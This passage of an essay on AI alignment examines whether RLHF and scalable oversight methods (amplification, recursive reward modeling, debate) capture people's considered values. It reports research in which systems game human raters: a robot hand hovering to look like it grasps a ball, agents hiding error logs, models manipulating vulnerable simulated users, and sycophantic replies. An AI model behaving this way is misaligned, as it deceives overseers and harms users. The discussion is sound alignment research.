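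The measurements of people still hold despite this criticism, because the raters had the passage and still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model. The criticism does cast doubt on how often ordinary training produces such a model. The repaired run shows that when a reward model can check an answer against its source, answering correctly can be the easiest way to get a high score. Raters who catch the missing loan fee have the same effect.

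### What the rater cannot see

More time would not always help raters. In an early RLHF demonstration, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead, so raters sometimes believed it was holding the ball, and watching the video for longer would not have corrected them.

Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and colleagues studied in 2024 what RLHF does when raters see only part of what happens. They proved that under certain conditions RLHF must lead to at least one of two failures, assuming that raters judge by their beliefs about what happened and choose according to a Boltzmann formula. In deceptive inflation, the system makes its work look better than it is. An agent that installs software might hide the error messages from the log that raters read. In overjustification, the system does worse work to make a good impression, perhaps by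 choosing a slower method that fills the log with reassuring detail. Emmons discusses both failures in Daniel Filan's podcast interview *33 - RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* (2024).

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose a correction. They treat the value of a piece of behavior as a sum over its features, with each feature weighted by how much the person cares about it:

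G = Σ λ_f · R_f

Here λ_f is how far feature f is really present and R_f is what it is worth to the person. The person's rating uses the features she *believes* are present, ε_f:

rating = Σ ε_f · R_f

Suppose a cleaning robot's raters see only the living room. In one clip, the robot cleans the floor but breaks a vase in the hall, and the raters give it a 2 because they believe it only cleaned the floor. Ordinary RLHF credits the 2 to everything the robot did, including breaking the vase. If the developers know what the raters believed, they can credit the 2 to the clean floor alone. If raters then give −3 to another clip that shows a clean floor and a broken vase, the broken vase must be worth −5, and the correct score for the first clip is also −3. If no clip leads a rater to believe that a vase is broken, the ratings contain no information about vases. Lang and Forré prove that the developers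 can recover the raters' values completely if the raters' beliefs across all the clips cover the combinations of features that can occur.

Correcting ratings for raters' mistaken beliefs is a real but narrow idealization. Yudkowsky makes the same correction for Fred, who chooses the wrong one of two boxes because he is mistaken about which holds a diamond. The correction requires knowing both what the raters believed and what the system did, which is hard when people cannot follow the system's work. Lang and Forré suggest that language models could help represent the raters' beliefs, but their work is entirely theoretical so far.

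A rater may also see a clip clearly but misjudge the system that produced it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. The short road is better for a faultless driver but worse for one who sometimes drifts. If a rater prefers the short road because she overestimates the car, training on her rating may lead the car to take that road and drift off the cliff.

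Researchers tested whether people's beliefs about how well a simulated car drives change their ratings. Some participants first watched a video of the car driving well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither. All then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally along the same route, once faster and once more cautiously. The researchers recruited 259 people and analyzed 46 in each group after removing those who failed attention checks. They used only the answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

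People who had seen the crash chose caution more often than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. In random pairs with one person from each group, the person who saw the crash would be the more cautious one 31 percentage points more often than the reverse. Neither group differed significantly from people who had watched no video. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters a representative sample of the system's current behavior before they rate, which would cost little. They warn that a company could also steer the labels by showing raters flattering clips.

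### Preferences that the system changes

In the cases so far, the rater had poor information but her values stayed the same. A system that deals with the same person for months can also change what she wants. Suppose a man rates his news feed once a month. In January he would give calm reporting 5 and angry reporting 2, but after six months of angry reporting he would give it 9. A calm feed would total 60 points over the year. An angry feed would total 66, with 12 from the first six months and 54 from the last six. A system that maximizes the year's ratings will therefore show him angry reporting, although a year of it would total only 24 by his January standards.

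The same figures would fit a man who starts out bored by opera and comes to love it. Most people would welcome that change, but nobody could tell it from the other change by the ratings alone.

Micah Carroll and colleagues formalized this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which allows a person's reward function to change over time and the system's actions to affect it. They compared eight ways of defining what the system should aim for, such as satisfying the person's initial preferences, their final ones, or those they have at each moment. Each definition either gave the system a reason to influence people in undesirable ways or made it too cautious to be very useful. They concluded that a straightforward solution may not exist.

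Ordinary RLHF has only a weak version of this incentive, because it scores one answer or conversation at a time and the raters don't live with the results. The incentive grows when developers train on feedback from users. In another 2024 experiment, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that this training can produce manipulation but gives little evidence about how many real people would be manipulated.

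Changing preferences are a problem for idealization too. Someone who loves angry news in December may sincerely say, after long and well-informed reflection, that their December taste is better than their earlier one. Carlsmith's altruist, who would become an egoist by reading a certain novel, may likewise endorse egoism on reflection after reading it.

### Collecting better verdicts

A shopper who rates an assistant at the end of a conversation has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant's words influence the guess. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues argue in *RLHS* (2025) that this is why RLHF can reward an assistant for saying that a television has a feature when the assistant doesn't know. To improve ratings, they propose showing the evaluator a plausible outcome before asking for the rating, so that the shopper learns that the television lacks the feature and rates the advice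 accordingly.

The researchers simulated the outcomes because waiting for real ones would be slow, and they showed mathematically that simulated outcomes help even when the AI's own model of the world produces them. Their experiments covered shopping, restaurants and online courses, with a language model playing the users during training. Ordinary RLHF raised users' satisfaction while making them worse off, and training on hindsight ratings largely prevented this. In a separate study with real people, the assistants trained on hindsight ratings were better at helping them reach their goals and also received higher satisfaction ratings.

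Hindsight gives raters some of the knowledge required by CEV's "knew more" condition, and it doesn't need a philosophical theory of idealization. But it can only correct errors that outcomes reveal. The Parisians who burned cats saw the outcome at once and enjoyed it, so hindsight would not have corrected them.

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman tried to elicit people's values more directly in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked participants how ChatGPT should respond to a difficult question, such as one from a girl considering an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what they thought mattered in the situation and wrote a short description of the value behind their answer. Participants then read stories in which someone moved from acting on one value to acting on another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.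 The researchers combined these judgments into a "moral graph", with arrows from values to those judged wiser, and favored values that many arrows pointed to.

"What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?" tested moral graph elicitation with a representative sample of 500 Americans on three deliberately divisive questions. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the final moral graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it themselves often rose to the top, although nobody had told participants to give those women extra weight.

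These figures measure people's approval of the procedure. They don't show how many participants gave up their own value for one they judged wiser, or whether the winning values would still win after a longer discussion. Among these methods, the procedure is still the closest practical approximation of CEV, because participants judge which changes they would count as growth instead of which answer they like. In Yudkowsky's terms, the result is a short-distance volition, and a value that everyone in the sample would find outlandish cannot win.

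### L. A. Paul's question

Both methods assume that raters can understand the case in front of them. The philosopher L. A. Paul questioned this after a talk at Yale by Brian Christian, the author of a book on AI alignment. The forum post *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* contains a transcript. Paul pointed out that the raters in the backflip experiment, which Christian had described, already knew what a backflip was, so they could recognize a better one. She was concerned about entirely new kinds of events, such as a pandemic, a president who ignores the rule of law, and the internet. People are bad at predicting or describing such things beforehand, and once they arrive, earlier judgments that one thing is better than another may no longer hold.

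Christian agreed and talked about systems that represent their own uncertainty accurately. Paul answered that being unsure whether something is A, B or C is different from meeting something that fits none of the categories.

One reader didn't see this as a criticism of RLHF, since developers can use RLHF to train a model to ask questions when it is confused about people's preferences. Another replied that the model must also be confused at the right times. He added that developers could in theory expose it to many radically unfamiliar events, but he knew of no one doing so. A third commenter thought that even with unlimited feedback on known situations, countless possible systems would agree on all of those situations and differ on others.

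One reply further distinguished two kinds of case. In the first, the AI doesn't know the answer, but it is obvious to people. In the second, people's preferences are not yet settled, and several futures would be acceptable continuations of how we have lived so far, so picking one partly creates the preference. The commenter expected systems that treat every case as the first kind to handle the obvious questions well but settle the open ones by processes we wouldn't approve of.

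Paul's point also affects hindsight and the moral graph. Someone comparing two policies for the internet in 1985 could not have reached a considered judgment by thinking for another hour, because she lacked the necessary experience. Yudkowsky's conditions of knowing more and growing up together would cover her case in principle. No procedure for collecting ratings does so until people have lived with the new thing, by which time it may have changed them.

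### Bad data or a missing standard

A defender of RLHF can answer most of this evidence by blaming how developers collect the data. The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't require raters to work for one minute, without sources and with a poor camera angle. The same training would produce a better model if the raters were relevant experts with more time and a full view of the system's behavior.

For errors of fact, this is largely right. Researchers could count raters' mistakes only because someone had already worked out the correct answers under better conditions, and results in the reading experiment improved dramatically once both models had the full text. Cost is a serious practical obstacle, but a harder one is that developers can only repair errors they notice. Wen and colleagues point out that a convincing wrong answer can also fool developers who spot-check a model's answers.

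Accepting this defense also means accepting that RLHF can use considered judgments but does not require them. Deciding to give raters an hour, a library or a simulated outcome means choosing how to idealize their judgment. Indirect normativity makes that choice part of the goal itself, whereas in RLHF a project manager makes it through the budget and instructions.

It is less clear what better data about values would be, since reasonable ways of idealizing the same rater may give different results. Researchers also have no known correct answers to check ratings against, which explains why they have done so little of this work.

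Existing studies measure whether people's verdicts are stable, which is a narrower question. Kyle Boerstler and colleagues (2024) asked people in repeated sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney, and participants changed their answers on controversial cases between a tenth and a fifth of the time. This shows that many quick moral verdicts are unstable, but a verdict can also be stable and unreflective, as the cat-burners' presumably was.

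Myra Cheng and colleagues come closer to measuring this difference in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). In two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives, a sycophantic assistant left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated its replies as higher in quality and trusted it more. A lack of information doesn't explain those ratings, since the participants knew the conflict better than any assistant could. However, some of them may have been right, and trying to repair a relationship is not always wiser. A better test would ask the same people to rate the same conversation again a few months later, after they had lived with the results of how they handled the conflict.

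## Whether iterated oversight supplies the missing reflection

Extra time, reference material or a simulation of the outcome can improve a rater's verdict, but a capable enough system will eventually produce work that no rater can judge even with that help. Defenders of learning from human feedback can reply with iterated oversight, in which people use each trained system to help them judge the next. If each system leaves its overseer a little better informed, the overseer may gradually become the knowledgeable, patient judge who is only hypothetical in CEV.

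### An overseer who grows with the agent

Christiano made this reply when he proposed approval-directed agents, which take whatever action they expect their overseer to rate highest. He would start with simple agents and simple overseers and scale up both in parallel. He expected this to lead to the desired limit if the simple overseers approve of more powerful overseers taking over and can recognize real improvements.

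Hugh, the overseer in Christiano's example, would probably meet the condition about approval, since he loses little by letting an assistant check his sums. Recognizing an improvement is harder, because Hugh has to judge someone who knows more than he does. Yudkowsky raises this difficulty with a version of Fred who is a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could say what a friendly AI's code should look like, and along the way he would reject many of the beliefs he grew up with. Yudkowsky asks whether today's Fred would recognize any of the future Freds he might become.

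Christiano's answer is to take small steps. In Fred's case, he only has to see that a Fred who can read would judge some questions better than he does, and the Fred who can read then assesses the next step. The present Fred never has to assess the scholar he might be in ten years. Small changes are easier to predict than one large change, and the assistants people gain from each step can help them with the next.

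The argument, at its strongest, is that people can often judge work they could not do themselves, so an overseer can train a helper that outdoes her at some narrow task. The helper only has to improve her judgment a little for the next system to be better than the last. Nobody has to define an ideal judge in advance, which Carlsmith found no privileged way to do, because the overseers decide at each step what counts as better. CEV and Christiano's own 2012 formalization have a machine predict what people would conclude in circumstances that never arise, but under iterated oversight people actually do the reflecting, with help, and developers can train on their conclusions. Christiano thought this turned a speculative scheme into something that people could start building at once.

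Christiano also expected mistakes to do less harm. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, his agent Arthur does lackluster work, and Hugh will probably notice and correct it, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem from him. But Christiano left open whether people with AI assistants can come to understand everything their AI systems understand. An overseer who can't will sometimes rate a clever mistake above a good action.

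### Amplification and distillation

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei turned the idea into a training procedure with two alternating steps. In amplification, a person H answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current agent, X. In distillation, developers train X to give the same answer on its own. The improved X then helps H with further questions. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) defines Amp(M) as the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

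Suppose H must decide which of two public transport designs for a city is better. She asks X which design would be more useful, which would cost less and what could go wrong with each. At first X answers at random, so she relies on her own judgment, and X learns to copy her simplest answers. Later X can give a sensible estimate of construction costs. H can then answer the whole question about cost slightly better, and X learns to imitate the better answer. She can then leave that question to X and turn to something harder. Because H's time is limited, a second model learns how she splits questions and combines answers, and generates X's training data in her place.

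Suppose H spends ten minutes on each question and asks three subquestions. After one round, X imitates H alone. After two, it imitates H helped by three copies of herself, or four people in all. The team grows to thirteen after the third round and 29,524 after the tenth. At ten minutes each, 29,524 people would do about 4,900 hours of thinking, or two and a half working years. If all goes well, as Christiano and colleagues put it, the trained agent approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. The agent answers directly, and may reach its answer by a quite different route from the team's.

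Amplification imitates the "thought faster" condition in CEV. It also avoids some of the trouble with long reflection. Each session lasts ten minutes under ordinary conditions, so nobody has to spend centuries in a box and perhaps lose interest in the real world.

The method also doesn't need a theory of human error, because it gives people more thinking power and records what they decide instead of trying to separate their preferences from their mistakes.

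H's values enter when she combines the answers, which requires deciding how much extra usefulness justifies a higher cost and which risks are worth taking. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn to make these decisions from her as it becomes more competent. The team of 29,524 is therefore more capable than H, but its values are no better. If H gives no weight to the people who use a bus route that one design would abolish, her copies won't either, however well they predict the inconvenience.

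The procedure assumes that a person can coordinate several copies of X to do better than one copy. The improvement can be small, since ten copies that together do 10% better than one still give X something to learn from. Human organizations often outperform individuals despite office politics, which copies trained only to answer the question they are given don't have. Christiano and colleagues tested the training only on small puzzles, with a hand-written program in H's place, so their results don't show whether people can split up real questions.

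### Recursive reward modeling

Recursive reward modeling keeps more of ordinary RLHF. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes training a first agent, A₁, on a user's feedback in the usual way. A₁ then helps the user evaluate what A₂ does while she trains it, A₂ helps her evaluate A₃, and so on. The method is meant for work that people can't easily evaluate, such as machine code or the release of a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects take time to appear.

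One of their examples is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a novel to produce a single rating is slow and expensive, but a helper could summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing a novel, and most educated people could do them. In the loan example, the helper might be an agent trained to list every charge in a contract. A rater who would not find the annual fee in one minute can read a list of five charges in that time and see that answer A leaves one out.

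Help of this kind imitates the condition that we "knew more". It does for the rater what opening the boxes would do for Fred.

The chain works only if each helper's task is simpler and narrower than that of the agent it helps to evaluate, and if evaluating is easier than doing. The user's list of things to check must also be complete. If nobody checks whether the novel copies another book, the next agent may learn to copy, because copying improves its scores on the other checks. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent draw up the list and another point out what is missing. They leave open whether mistakes accumulate from one agent to the next or whether training can dampen them. If the mistakes stay within bounds, they think one could argue for the whole chain by something like mathematical induction, in which the first agent is aligned and each aligned agent makes the next one aligned.

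As the chain grows, the user does a smaller share of the evaluation. Leike and colleagues compare it to a company in which each manager assesses only the people who report to them. The user has a say at every level, but agents fill in more of the details as she comes to trust them. The proposal concerns one agent and one user, and Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences the agent should follow. The proposal therefore has no counterpart to the condition that we "had grown up farther together".

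### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose helping a human judge evaluate an agent's answer by having a second agent argue against it. The two agents state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and then the judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. One agent's gain is the other's loss. For example, when asked where the judge should go on vacation, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one of them doesn't expect another statement to change the judge's mind.

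The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a billion, which is too many for the judge to count. She must also say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then has to split that half in the same way. After about thirty splits they are arguing about a single number, so the judge only has to check the addition at each step and whether that number is prime.

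Irving and colleagues generalize this with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing a problem takes. They imagine a judge limited to calculations whose length grows moderately with the size of the question. On its own, the judge can solve the problems in a class called P. It can solve those in NP by checking one agent's answers, and those in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. Computer scientists believe each class is larger than the one before.

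Real agents do not play perfectly, and later theoretical work has tried to allow for this. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) studies protocols in which the agent arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even with limited computing time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) counts a protocol as successful only if the first agent answers almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium, meaning whenever neither agent could do better by changing only its own strategy.

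Debate gives the judge knowledge, as recursive reward modeling does. With the loans, Bob would quote the line of the contract that mentions the annual fee, and the judge would only have to read that line. Debate also comes closest to growing up together, since the judge forms an opinion by hearing people's likely objections and the answers to them. However, the judge doesn't argue back, and the agents don't learn from each other as people in a conversation do, because an agent that changes its position halfway through loses.

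Debate has a rough equivalent of CEV's rule about keeping options open. Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward an agent that pleads ignorance and shows that the ignorance is justified. Alice, for example, might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to rank, whereas an ordinary reward model has to score both.

Judges bring their own beliefs to a debate, so if Alice opens with a false statement that the judge already accepts, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. *Confirmation bias* (2025) suggests that in some important settings judges will see the answer before or while they evaluate it, or will at least expect a particular one. Irving and colleagues propose using several judges, training them, or giving more weight to the better ones, but they leave open whether people judge well enough for honest debaters to win.

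### An error that nobody can recognize

The loan example can show what several rounds of help would achieve. The figures here are purely illustrative. Imagine a large batch of comparisons like that one, in which answer A hides an error and answer B is correct. As before, unaided raters catch 30% of the errors, and whoever misses an error chooses A. One error in five is of a kind that no participant, human or machine, can recognize. Among the other errors, each round of help halves the number that raters miss. After n rounds, raters catch

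80% − 50% × (1/2)ⁿ

of all the errors.

| Rounds of help | Errors caught | Reward lead of the wrong answer, r(A) − r(B) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.85 |
| 1 | 55% | −0.20 |
| 2 | 67.5% | −0.73 |
| 3 | 73.75% | −1.03 |
| Limit | 80% | −1.39 |

One round of help reverses the learned preference. With the weak drift penalty used earlier (β = 0.1), a system trained on unaided labels gives the wrong answer 99.98% of the time. After one round it gives the correct answer 88% of the time, and after two rounds more than 99.9%.

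For a fifth of the errors, raters choose A every time, with or without help, because they can't see what is wrong with it. A crude reward model that gives all A answers one score and all B answers another will still favor B on these questions, because raters prefer B on average. A more capable reward model, which can tell the kinds of error apart, will learn that raters always prefer A here, and so will give worse results on these questions than the crude one.

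The example also assumes that helpers never make matters worse. Suppose that in each round, three errors in every hundred are added to the blind spot because raters now rely on a helper that overlooks them. Raters then catch 30%, 52%, 61.5%, 64.75% and 64.9% of the errors, and from the fifth round on they catch fewer. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes would accumulate like this in real training.

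Factual blind spots often come to light through their consequences, as when borrowers eventually pay the fee and complain, but blind spots about values may last much longer. Suppose H is one of the sixteenth-century Parisians who enjoyed watching cats burn. A team of 29,524 copies of him might learn a lot about cats, including how much they suffer, and still give that suffering no weight.

A defender can reply that the helpers need not share H's blind spot. A language model is trained on a wide range of writing, including arguments against cruelty that H never heard. In a debate, one agent could win by finding an argument that persuades him, perhaps by comparing the cat with a dog he is fond of. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that little is known about whether this would work. They accept that someone could believe debate works for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog, and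 still doubt that it would talk people out of mistaken moral sentiments. They suggest choosing a subject on which people judging alone tend to be biased, then checking whether the bias changes as debates get longer.

### More thought, same values

Even a judge without blind spots might keep the wrong priorities. Two of Yudkowsky's conditions, that we "were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together", would change the judge herself as well as what she knows. Amplification copies her as she is. If Fred hates Steve and wants him dead, a large team of his copies could plan the killing better and justify it more persuasively.

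Fred also hopes to outgrow his hatred, so he might use some of the extra thought to ask whether hatred is behind the plan, but amplification doesn't make him do so. Christiano thinks it is an advantage that the overseer's abilities grow while his values stay the same, and as far as safety goes, he has a point. Yudkowsky doubts the scheme as a whole but accepts that an exact imitation of a person would be as well aligned as that person. He doesn't accept that the same is true of a system that learns to maximize people's approval, as RLHF systems do.

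Between rounds, overseers also argue with colleagues, read and change their minds, and these changes affect the next round of ratings. This is a real counterpart to growing up together, but it may be too slow. Developers can train a new generation of systems within months, while societies took generations to turn against slavery. Debate could also expose judges to the wrong kind of social influence, because an agent rewarded for persuading a judge searches for whatever persuades that judge. Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to leave some influences out, and not to search for "the most appealing trash-talk TV show".

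### Knowing what to ask

Helpers have to decide what to bring to a person's attention. A household robot that asks whether it may move six centimeters to the right is usually wasting its owner's time, but the question is important if a cat is sitting between the robot and the wall. To tell these cases apart, the robot must already know something about what its owner values. A helper that summarizes a contract or picks subquestions about a bus network makes the same kind of choice many times. Where people's views are unsettled, its wording may even determine their answer. A really good helper therefore seems to need the idealized values that the procedure was supposed to discover.

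This sets the standard too high. A considerate host can look after a visitor from a very different culture without knowing what the visitor would want after years of reflection. She learns what she can, proceeds carefully and asks when something might matter. She will make mistakes, though probably not disastrous ones. Likewise, a helper doesn't need a finished theory of people's values, but does need a rough idea of what might matter to them. A language model may well have that.

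Debate reduces the burden further, because the person doesn't have to think of the question. In amplification, H must come up with subquestions that would expose a bad answer. Irving and colleagues note that debate can work even when no human could find such a question, since the opposing agent has an incentive to find it. They add that amplification could have the same advantage if developers trained the system that asks the subquestions as an adversary.

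Debate helps when an answer has a flaw to expose, but it helps less with questions such as whether to tell a friend that her partner is cheating. One agent may win by appealing to loyalty to the friend and the other by appealing to the couple's privacy, and the verdict may depend on who spoke last. An AI assistant could ask the judge how she wants such questions presented, but she may have no settled view about that either.

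### Plans and philosophy

Recursive reward modeling relies on the assumption that judging is easier than doing, and debate relies on the assumption that judging is easier than debating. Leike and colleagues make an exception to the first assumption for yes-or-no questions, where checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. They think the assumption holds again if the user asks for an explanation, because people can usually check an explanation more easily than they can produce one.

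Iterated oversight is harder to apply to philosophy and long-range strategy, where good work is hard to recognize. Someone who reads two essays, one arguing that pleasure is the only good and one denying it, may find both convincing. A twenty-year plan for a city's water supply takes twenty years to test. One suggestion is that people as gifted as John von Neumann mostly chose mathematics over philosophy or strategy because others can recognize good mathematics. If that is right, the difficulty predates AI, and nobody has solved it for humans either.

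Irving and colleagues describe a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which one debater says that the first mistake is in a particular lemma. A judge who doesn't know what the terms mean may still be able to follow the dispute down to one small inference and check whether it obeys the rules of logic. Moral and strategic arguments can seldom be reduced to a single step like this. They often depend on how several considerations combine, and Irving and colleagues are confident that debate works in such cases only when the combination is as simple as addition. Sound reasoning may also need methods that people don't yet understand, and an agent might be unable to convince a judge that those methods work.

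In the illustrative figures, such subjects would have a larger share of errors that nobody can recognize. Suppose that share is 60% and that unaided raters catch only 10% of the errors. With successive rounds of help, raters catch 25%, then 32.5%, then 36.25%, approaching 40%. The wrong answer still wins at least 60% of the comparisons, so the learned preference never reverses, however many rounds the developers run. Under these assumptions, help corrects the ranking only if people and their helpers can together recognize more than half of the errors.

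Defenders can reply that an honest agent may decline to answer. Irving and colleagues would accept honest ignorance and are worried about successful lies. Defenders also argue that the right comparison is with a world without AI helpers. AI may well speed up technology more than philosophy, but the gap between them was already growing, and critics would have to show that AI makes it grow faster. Both replies help defend iterated oversight against the charge that it makes things worse, but neither shows that it produces considered judgments about values.

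### Approval without amplification

Other critics doubt that these procedures could produce a powerful system. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky says that Christiano's answers to particular objections seem to make other difficulties worse, and that he can't see any one concrete version of the scheme in which everything works. For example, the first helper must already be very capable if it is to build better helpers without going astray. People would then have to produce it by ordinary training on human labels, which is the danger that the gradual approach was meant to avoid.

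Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of AI with brain-like learning, argued in 2026 that none of the amplification methods would work very well. He expects the systems they produce to matter about as much to the problem of superintelligence as internet search engines do. An agent considers several plans a second, or millions a year, so no human can inspect them all and a learned substitute has to judge them instead. The substitute may judge plans differently from the person it replaces. It also inherits her limits, and she can't assess an idea for futuristic nanotechnology if she doesn't understand its terms. Amplification would strengthen the overseer to deal with this, but Byrnes doesn't believe it would go far enough.

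Byrnes still sees promise in approval direction, and he takes human pride as a model for it. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest too. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval but wouldn't trick Hugh to get it, because when he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The imagined Hugh judges the plan itself, whereas RLHF rewards a system based on a rater's judgment of the finished result, so a successful trick earns reward. Since some people do think as Alex does, Byrnes concludes that approval direction is compatible with powerful general intelligence.

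Byrnes acknowledges that he offers no design for such a system. One reader objected that if the imagined approval drifts away from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes notes that Alex is moved by what he believes Hugh values, whether or not he is right. Pride might protect an overseer from deception, but it wouldn't make the overseer's judgment more considered.

His case against amplification is mostly about how capable the resulting systems could become. If he is right, amplification could still improve the ratings behind ordinary assistants, but would be of little use for the superintelligence Bostrom had in mind.

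### What changes on the four tests

Iterated oversight, like plain RLHF, defines its standard by a procedure for discovering it. The two differ most on idealization, the test that RLHF fails. An overseer with a list of criticisms, a team of assistants and an opponent to point out mistakes knows more than a rater with only a minute, and has in effect thought for longer. Iterated oversight therefore passes the test modestly, as Christiano's few hours at a desk do. Each step covers only a short distance in Yudkowsky's sense, though many short steps could lead somewhere that the first overseers would find strange. Yudkowsky's conditions about becoming better people and growing up together remain mostly unmet.

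Iterated oversight is also better at working out new implications. A helper can point out that a reply the raters liked omits a fee, and the raters can change their verdict in light of what else they care about. The system still won't act on an implication that its overseers reject or never hear about.

Iterated oversight makes new comparisons and retraining a regular part of the method, so the news in June about giving water to small babies would affect the system in the next round. The method therefore passes the test of following improvements in the judges' views, but only until developers stop running new rounds, after which the last reward model is as fixed as any other.

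Developers can also use later rounds to find out that earlier judges were wrong. An overseer in the third round may discover that the first raters chose the wrong loan, and the developers can then treat the old labels as poor evidence instead of as the standard. Nobody checks the labels from the last round, so they remain the standard, including any mistakes that the final overseers and their helpers share.

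## What experiments with AI-assisted raters have found

Iterated oversight depends on assistants bringing a rater's verdicts closer to those she would give with more knowledge and time. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind describes this aim in terms close to idealization, saying the training signal should be as good as if the overseer understood all the system's reasons for an output and had "unlimited ability to reflect on the correct decision". Like the studies of unaided raters, most experiments test assisted judges on questions with known answers.

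### Non-experts working with a stronger model

In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer difficult questions while chatting with a language model that sometimes made mistakes. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. The researchers suggested that participants succeeded partly by cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information.

Gabriel Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed these data for *Confirmation bias* and proposed a simpler explanation, that people may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly, though they may have kept talking because the question was hard. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a person knows 30% of the answers and guesses the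 rest, so that she scores 65% alone. If the model is right 75% of the time and she defers to it whenever she would have guessed, she scores 82.5%. This is higher than either would score alone, but she has corrected the model only on questions she already knew the answer to. With a model that is right 95% of the time, she would score 96.5%, only 1.5 points more than the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also ran two experiments of their own with a 2023 version of GPT-4, telling participants that it was usually but not always right. In one, they recruited 192 people to answer specialist questions, of which the model alone got 75% right. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it, and the other half only chatted. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong but didn't help overall. In the other experiment, participants checked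 the model's long answers by searching the internet, and some also received research advice from the model. The advice didn't help overall. Both groups became more confident in the model's answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong. Thirty minutes of checking corrected most raters in the loan example, but people who expect a system to be right may spend the time confirming what it told them.

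Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had more success with a task raters already do, judging whether a sentence written by Google's Gemini is accurate. They used 1,918 sentences that careful raters had already labeled. Online raters were right 75.1% of the time individually, and 80.6% when the researchers took the majority verdict on each sentence. An AI fact-checker that searched the web was right 87.7% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

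Assistance for the human raters then raised accuracy to 91.3%. Search results and quoted evidence helped most. When raters also saw the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much. Once the raters had improved with practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the more leading kinds of assistance made their verdicts worse. The right kind of assistance therefore changes as raters gain experience, which complicates any plan to repeat the same procedure over many rounds.

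### Critics, advocates and debates

An assistant can also point out flaws. William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that critiques written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries, and Nat McAleese and colleagues found the same for computer code in 2024. The models sometimes invented problems. Jain and colleagues report that McAleese's critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models are better at finding flaws, but that the flaws in their own answers are harder to find. Whether oversight keeps up depends on whether models get better at finding flaws faster than their own flaws get harder to find.

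In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues introduced a baseline for testing debate that they called consultancy, in which a single advocate argues for one answer, which is wrong half of the time, and responds to the judge's questions. In their experiment, the advocates could read a story that the judge couldn't see. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy when skilled people did the debating, but not when copies of GPT-4 did. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

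In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues obtained better results with language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made judges more accurate. When there was only one advocate, judges agreed with stronger advocates more often and were right less often. In a talk titled *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael said that the AI judge had believed the lone advocate about 90% of the time. A judge that does this whether or not the advocate is right will be right 50% of the time if the advocate is wrong half of the time.

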